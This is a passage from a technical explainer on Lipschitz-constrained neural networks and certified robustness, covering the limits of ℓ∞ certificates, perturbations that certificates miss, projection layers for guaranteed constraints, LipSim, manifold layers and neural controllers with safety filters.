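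A designer can limit the layers' ℓ∞ constants instead, but many common architectures then have a severe weakness. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Bohang Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows this with very simple tasks. In one, the input has d values, each 0 or 1, and the network must detect whether any of them is 1. Checking whether the largest value exceeds ½ solves the task with a certified ℓ∞ radius of ½.

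Now take a network in which the absolute weights into each neuron add up to at most 1, and each activation function acts on one number at a time with a slope between −1 and 1. Start from the all-zero input and switch on one value at a time:

1. Switching on value i changes a first-layer neuron by at most |wᵢ|, where wᵢ is its weight for that value. Averaged over all d choices of i, the change is at most 1/d.
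2. The activation function cannot increase any of these changes.
3. A neuron in the next layer combines the changes with absolute weights that add up to at most 1, so its average change is also at most 1/d. The same holds for every later layer.

For at least one choice of i, the final score therefore moves by at most 1/d, so the network cannot certify both that input and the all-zero input beyond a radius of 1/(2d). With 3,072 values, that radius is 0.00016 instead of 0.5.

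Activations that sort several values together avoid this limit, because the largest value rises by 1 whichever input is switched on. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to build SortNet, which certified about 40% of CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The 74% record for adversarially trained networks is for the same perturbations.

### Changes that the certificate does not cover

Many everyday changes to an image are far larger in the ℓ2 norm than any radius in LipNeXt's table. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by one level gives a perturbation with a norm of 55/255, which a certificate at 36/255 does not cover. If the image has a vertical edge between black and white running its full height, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 96 values by the full range. That perturbation has a norm of 9.8, about 70 times the radius of 36/255. Rotating the image by 4° also moves the pixels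 near its border by about one pixel.

The network may still classify such images correctly, but developers have to test this or use a different certificate. They can apply smoothing to the transformation instead of the pixels, for example by rotating the image through many random angles. In *TSS* (2021), Linyi Li and colleagues used methods of this kind to certify 30.4% of ImageNet images against any rotation of up to 30°. Brau and colleagues point out that Lipschitz certificates can also use other measures of distance. For text, Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues measure distance by the number of edits.

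The certificate for a single image is valid wherever the image came from, but certified robust accuracy is an average over one test set and may be lower on shifted data. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the network may misclassify more of the images from it, including some with valid certificates.

The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that a formally verified program issued false certificates because the verification did not account for rounding when the network runs. Someone who controls the network's weights can produce such errors for ordinary test images at standard radii. Murray's method accounts for rounding and still takes only milliseconds per input, but Murray tested it on fully connected networks, not on large image models like LipNeXt.

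## Can one network have both guaranteed constraints and certified robustness?

A network can have both if its constraint set is convex and the same for every input. Give the backbone f a proven Lipschitz constant L, for example by building it from 1-Lipschitz layers, and follow it with an exact projection layer P. For any input change δ of length at most ε,

‖P(f(x + δ)) − P(f(x))‖ ≤ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ Lε

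and both outputs satisfy the constraint. The first inequality also works with local bounds. If a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation moves the raw output by more than 0.2, the final output can't move by more than 0.2 either.

### From the backbone to the final bound

In the reactor example, with feeds fixed at 10 and 8, the permitted outputs form a segment from (0, 10, 8) to (8, 2, 0). A network predicts the three outflows from temperature and pressure readings, and an attacker can shift the readings by up to 5 °C and 0.1 bar.

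Networks usually work with rescaled data, and each rescaling multiplies the Lipschitz constant. Suppose the program divides temperatures by 20 °C and pressures by 0.5 bar, and multiplies the backbone's outputs by 2. If the backbone's own constant is 1, the bound follows in four steps:

1. The rescaled inputs change by at most 0.25 and 0.2, a combined length of 0.32.
2. The backbone's output changes by at most 0.32.
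3. Multiplying by 2 gives a change of at most 0.64 in the raw outflows.
4. Projection onto the segment cannot increase this, so the final outflows also change by at most 0.64.

In physical units, the network's bound is 0.1 units of outflow per degree and 4 per bar, not the backbone's constant of 1. If the outputs have different scaling factors, the bound uses the largest one.

The constraint also tightens the bound for each outflow. Any change along the segment is a multiple of (1, −1, −1), so each outflow changes by the length of the total change divided by √3, which is at most 0.37. Without the projection layer, a single outflow could change by the full 0.64. In general, the bound for output i is √Πᵢᵢ · Lε, where Πᵢᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of the projection matrix for the equations.

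If the attacker can also alter the feed readings, the constraint set changes and the larger bound for input-dependent constraints applies. An iterative layer such as Πnet stops before it reaches the exact projection. If its output is always within η of that projection, the bound becomes Lε + 2η, and the inequalities hold only to within a tolerance.

Randomised smoothing can also give a network both properties, whatever its backbone. The program runs the network, including its projection layer, on many noisy copies of the input and averages the outputs. An average of points in a convex set stays in the set. If the set has diameter D and the noise has standard deviation σ, the exact average has a Lipschitz constant of at most D/(σ√(2π)). In the reactor, with σ = 0.5 in the rescaled inputs, the same attack could change the outflows by up to 3.5, a much weaker bound than 0.64. The program also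 cannot compute the exact average, only estimate it from samples.

### What a curved constraint adds

For a curved set with reach τ, a certificate also requires proof that the attack cannot push the raw output too far from the set. Let r₀ be the projection displacement for the original input. The distance to a set is a 1-Lipschitz function, so every perturbed raw output lies within r = r₀ + Lε of the set. If r is less than τ, Federer's bound limits the change in the final output to

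τ/(τ − r) · Lε

For the compass heading, the constraint set is the unit circle and τ = 1. Suppose the raw output is (0.9, 0) and Lε = 0.1. Then r = 0.2 and the projected output moves by at most 0.125, a turn of about 7.2°. The true worst case is 6.4°. If the raw output is (0.05, 0), r is 1.05 and there is no certificate. An attacker could move this raw output to the other side of the centre and reverse the heading, so the network should decline to answer.

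An allowance of 2η for stopping early works here too, but a small residual does not prove that η is small. In the earlier example with y₂ = y₁², the output of ENFORCE's module was still 0.003 from the nearest point when the residual was about 0.000006. The designer needs a value of η that holds for every raw output the attacker can reach.

Certifying the steps the program actually performs may be easier, provided their number is fixed. For the heading, a single linearised step stretches small changes by at most 1.28 when the raw output is at least 0.8 from the centre. The output therefore moves by at most 0.128, and its length is at most 1.025 instead of exactly 1. No published network seems to have a certificate of this kind for general nonlinear constraints.

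### LipSim

The best-developed example of combining guaranteed constraints with certified robustness comes from image comparison. A perceptual similarity metric turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the embeddings. DreamSim, a leading metric in 2023, uses cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) presents a version with robustness certificates.

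LipSim's encoder consists of 1-Lipschitz SLL layers. The network then adds a bias vector to the embedding to increase its norm, and projects the result onto the unit ball. The projection reduces any norm above 1 to exactly 1 and leaves other embeddings unchanged.

The length matters because cosine similarity can change quickly when an embedding is short. For example, the embedding (0.1, 0) has a similarity of 0 with (0, 1), but moving it by 0.1 to (0.1, 0.1) raises the similarity to 0.71. If both embeddings have length 1, the similarity is their inner product, so an image change of length ε alters the similarity by at most ε.

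The bias doesn't guarantee a length of 1, so LipSim gives no answer when the embedding is shorter than that. This never happened on the test data. Projection onto a ball is always 1-Lipschitz, although Ghazanfari and colleagues say this requires the embedding to have a length of at least 1. That condition is needed for the projected embedding to have unit length. Checking only the original image doesn't quite guarantee the bound on similarity, since an attack could shorten the embedding. Requiring a length of at least 1 + ε before the projection would rule this out.

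The main test shows a reference image and two variations of it, and the metric has to pick the variation that people found more similar. Let e, e₀ and e₁ be the three embeddings. The metric's margin is the size of ⟨e, e₁ − e₀⟩. An attack on the reference image moves e by at most ε, so the margin changes by at most ε‖e₁ − e₀‖, and

certified radius = margin / ‖e₁ − e₀‖

The general √2 formula would certify a radius of half the margin. With a margin of 0.1 and variations whose embeddings are 0.5 apart, the specialised formula certifies a radius of 0.2 instead of 0.05. The specialised certificate doesn't need the extra length of ε, because shortening e does not change which variation is closer in angle. Its radius cannot exceed 1, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

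Ghazanfari and colleagues first trained the encoder to imitate DreamSim's embeddings, then fine-tuned it on human choices with a hinge loss. A larger target margin lowered ordinary accuracy but raised certified accuracy:

| Target margin | No attack | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 35.4% | 11.2% |
| 0.5 | 82.9% | 66.4% | 44.9% | 23.5% |

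They also attacked the reference images with APGD, a stronger relative of PGD:

| Metric | No attack | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 46.3% | 16.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| LipSim | 85.6% | 82.9% | 79.8% | 72.2% | 61.8% |

Random guessing would score 50%. The attacked LipSim seems to be the version with a target margin of 0.2, since both have the same score without an attack. That version kept 82.9% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.5, but its certified score was only 11.2% at the smaller radius of 108/255 (0.42), which leaves much of its apparent robustness unproven. If LipSim's code shared the error found in the original SLL code, its certified scores would be too high.

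Later metrics do better under attack but offer no certificates. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used adversarial training on CLIP, an image encoder. One of their models scored 91.0% on the same dataset without an attack and 79.7% under an attack with an ℓ2 radius of 3, although it had not been trained on the human choices. Croce and colleagues question whether LipSim is practical, given its lower accuracy without an attack.

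Prototype classifiers can use a Lipschitz embedding in a similar way. They store one or more reference points, or prototypes, for each class and choose the class of the nearest one. Suppose the embedding is at distance d₁ from the nearest prototype and d₂ from a prototype of another class, and the two prototypes are s apart. The embedding must move at least (d₂² − d₁²)/(2s) to reach the boundary between them. With distances of 1 and 2 and prototypes 2.5 apart, this minimum is 0.6. If the encoder's Lipschitz constant is 3, the image must change by at least 0.2.

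*Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (Khalid and Paaßen, 2026) proves that dividing an embedding's radius by L gives a radius for the input. Their own networks have no certificates, because training only penalises the encoder when adding noise to a training image moves its embedding too far, which does not prove any value of L. Combining prototypes with Lipschitz training gave the most robust of the four designs they compared on three image datasets, but they tested it only with a weak, single-step attack.

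### Staying on a curved space

In some curved spaces, a network doesn't need a projection layer because every layer keeps its output in the space. Murari, Ghirardelli and colleagues (2026) developed such layers in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks on Hadamard Manifolds*, measuring distances along the space itself. A Hadamard manifold has no holes or sphere-like curvature, and exactly one shortest path joins any two of its points, so the circle is not one. Examples include hyperbolic space and, with a suitable distance, the symmetric positive definite matrices, which are commonly used to describe how several quantities vary together.

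Each layer moves its input towards a chosen point at infinity. A Busemann function b measures the input's position in that direction and falls by 1 for every unit of distance travelled. Moving all points equally far towards the same point at infinity never moves them further apart. However, the layer moves each point by a distance a(b) that depends on its position, so points can overshoot one another. Murari and colleagues prove that the layer is still 1-Lipschitz if a(b) is never negative and its slope stays between 0 and 2.

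For example, take two points on the same path with b = 1 and b = 2. If a(b) = 1.5b for positive b, they finish at −0.5 and −1, so the gap between them halves. With a(b) = 2b they finish at −1 and −2, so the gap is unchanged. With a(b) = 3b they finish at −2 and −4, so the gap doubles.

They tested the layers on 4,000 artificial points in a hyperbolic disc. On a 12-class task, attacks of hyperbolic radius 0.4 reduced an unconstrained network's accuracy from 92.7% to 38.7% and the 1-Lipschitz network's from 88.7% to 62.6%. A simpler network that could only make distance-preserving moves did about as well as the 1-Lipschitz network, so the new layers were not responsible for the advantage over the unconstrained network. The new layers did help on a two-class task with one class surrounding the other, where the simpler network reached only 60.8% without an attack and the new one was almost perfect.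 On that task, the unconstrained network was nearly as robust as the new one.

These are attack results, but certificates would be easy to compute. Each class score is the negative distance to a prototype, so a perturbation of size ε changes it by at most ε, and half the margin is a certified radius.

For positive definite matrices, the guarantee limits relative change. In the simplest case, the matrix is a single variance, and the distance between v and w is |ln(v/w)|. If an attack raises the input variance by 10%, the output variance can rise by at most 10%. But an output variance of 1,000 could still rise by 100, which may be more than an engineer can tolerate.

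### Safe control

In control, the constraints usually apply to the physical system, so a guarantee has to cover what happens after the network acts. Model predictive control plans several steps ahead within the system's limits, applies the first step and then plans again. Replanning at every step can be too slow for small devices. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, trained a network to imitate such a controller and derived conditions under which the network inherits the controller's safety guarantees.

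Let L_c and L_n be the Lipschitz constants of the controller and the network. If the network's error is at most e on the training data, its error at a state a distance d from the nearest training state is at most

e + (L_c + L_n)d

Alsmeier and colleagues allowed an error of 0.05, a tenth of the control range, for a simulated reactor with four concentrations. With e = 0.01, L_c = 3.15 and L_n = 3.5, every state has to lie within 0.006 of a training state. This required 6.4 million training states, and halving the distance would require about 16 times as many.

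The controller treats the network's error as a disturbance and plans within tighter limits to allow for it. This allowance can grow with every step of the plan. For a simulated drone with a 30-step plan, it removed 31% of the altitude range and 37% of the velocity range by the last constrained step.

On the reactor, the network broke no limits in 16,000 decisions and was about 35 times faster than the original controller. Its largest error was 0.0009, far below the permitted 0.05. However, the guarantee described as "certified" in the title rests on unproven conditions. The value of 3.15 for L_c is an estimate from 10,000 sample states, which could have missed a steeper region. The proof also requires the nearby training state to lie in the same region of smooth behaviour, and dense sampling does not ensure this.

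The bound on the network would also help against a false sensor reading. An error of size s in the measured state changes the command by at most 3.5s, and a designer could add that amount to the controller's allowance.

A safety filter checks the commands of an existing controller and replaces unsafe ones. *GUARDIAN* (2026) extends safety filters to systems that estimate their state with a neural network, for example from camera images. Verification software computes the range of states that the network could output for any input within an ℓ∞ distance ε of the one received, then widens that range by the network's known estimation error. The filter accepts a command only if it is safe for every state in the widened range. This combines robustness and constraints without limiting the network's Lipschitz constant.

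*GUARDIAN*'s filter switches abruptly between the proposed command and a safe one, so a small change in the input can make the final command jump. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) studies smoother filters, which rely on a value function that scores how safe each state is. It proves that, under mild conditions, the value function's Lipschitz constant scales with that of the margin function, which measures how close a state is to failure. A classifier that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" is therefore a poor margin function, because its output jumps between two values.

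*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses Lipschitz constants to limit how far the next state can be from one already verified as safe. A command is acceptable if that distance is smaller than the safety margin. The method estimates these constants locally during operation, so an underestimate could let an unsafe command through.

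*LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) projects a network's output onto the convex set defined by matrix inequalities, which engineers use to prove that a system is stable. The paper's theorem guarantees convergence to an output that satisfies these inequalities, but it does not limit how much the output changes when the input changes.

### When the right answer changes sharply

A Lipschitz limit L forces errors if the correct answer changes faster than L allows. Suppose two inputs are ε apart and their correct answers are D apart. The network's outputs can be at most Lε apart, so at least one is wrong by (D − Lε)/2 or more.

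Solutions to optimisation problems often jump in this way. Suppose a buyer splits an order between two suppliers, and the input q is the first supplier's price minus the second's. The cheapest choice is (0, 1) when q is positive and (1, 0) when it is negative. An L-Lipschitz network must be wrong by about 0.71 for some prices near q = 0, however large L is. But the two suppliers' prices are almost equal there, so with the best possible L-Lipschitz network, the buyer never overpays by more than about 0.09/L per unit ordered.

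The errors are more serious when the steep region matters for safety. In the drone example, Alsmeier and colleagues estimated that the controller's command changes by up to 20 newtons per unit of change in the state, and allowed the network a Lipschitz constant of up to 25. If the controller kept that slope over a distance of 1, a 1-Lipschitz network would be wrong by at least 9 newtons somewhere, three times the permitted error. But with a constant of 25, a sensor error of 0.1 could change the command by up to 2.5 newtons. A local bound can help if the steep regions are small, because the network can be less sensitive everywhere else.

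The approximation proofs that Brau and colleagues describe cover only single outputs, so they do not guarantee that a 1-Lipschitz network with several outputs can match the correct answer, even if that answer changes slowly enough. A designer could use a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each of d outputs, but the combined Lipschitz constant could then be as large as √d.

If the permitted set consists of separate pieces, a Lipschitz network cannot switch between them without producing forbidden outputs, however large its Lipschitz constant. Suppose a vehicle's plan must pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and the best side depends on the starting position. A Lipschitz network's plan changes continuously with the starting position, so switching sides would produce a forbidden plan somewhere in between. The network must either use the same side every time or return no plan for some starting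 positions.
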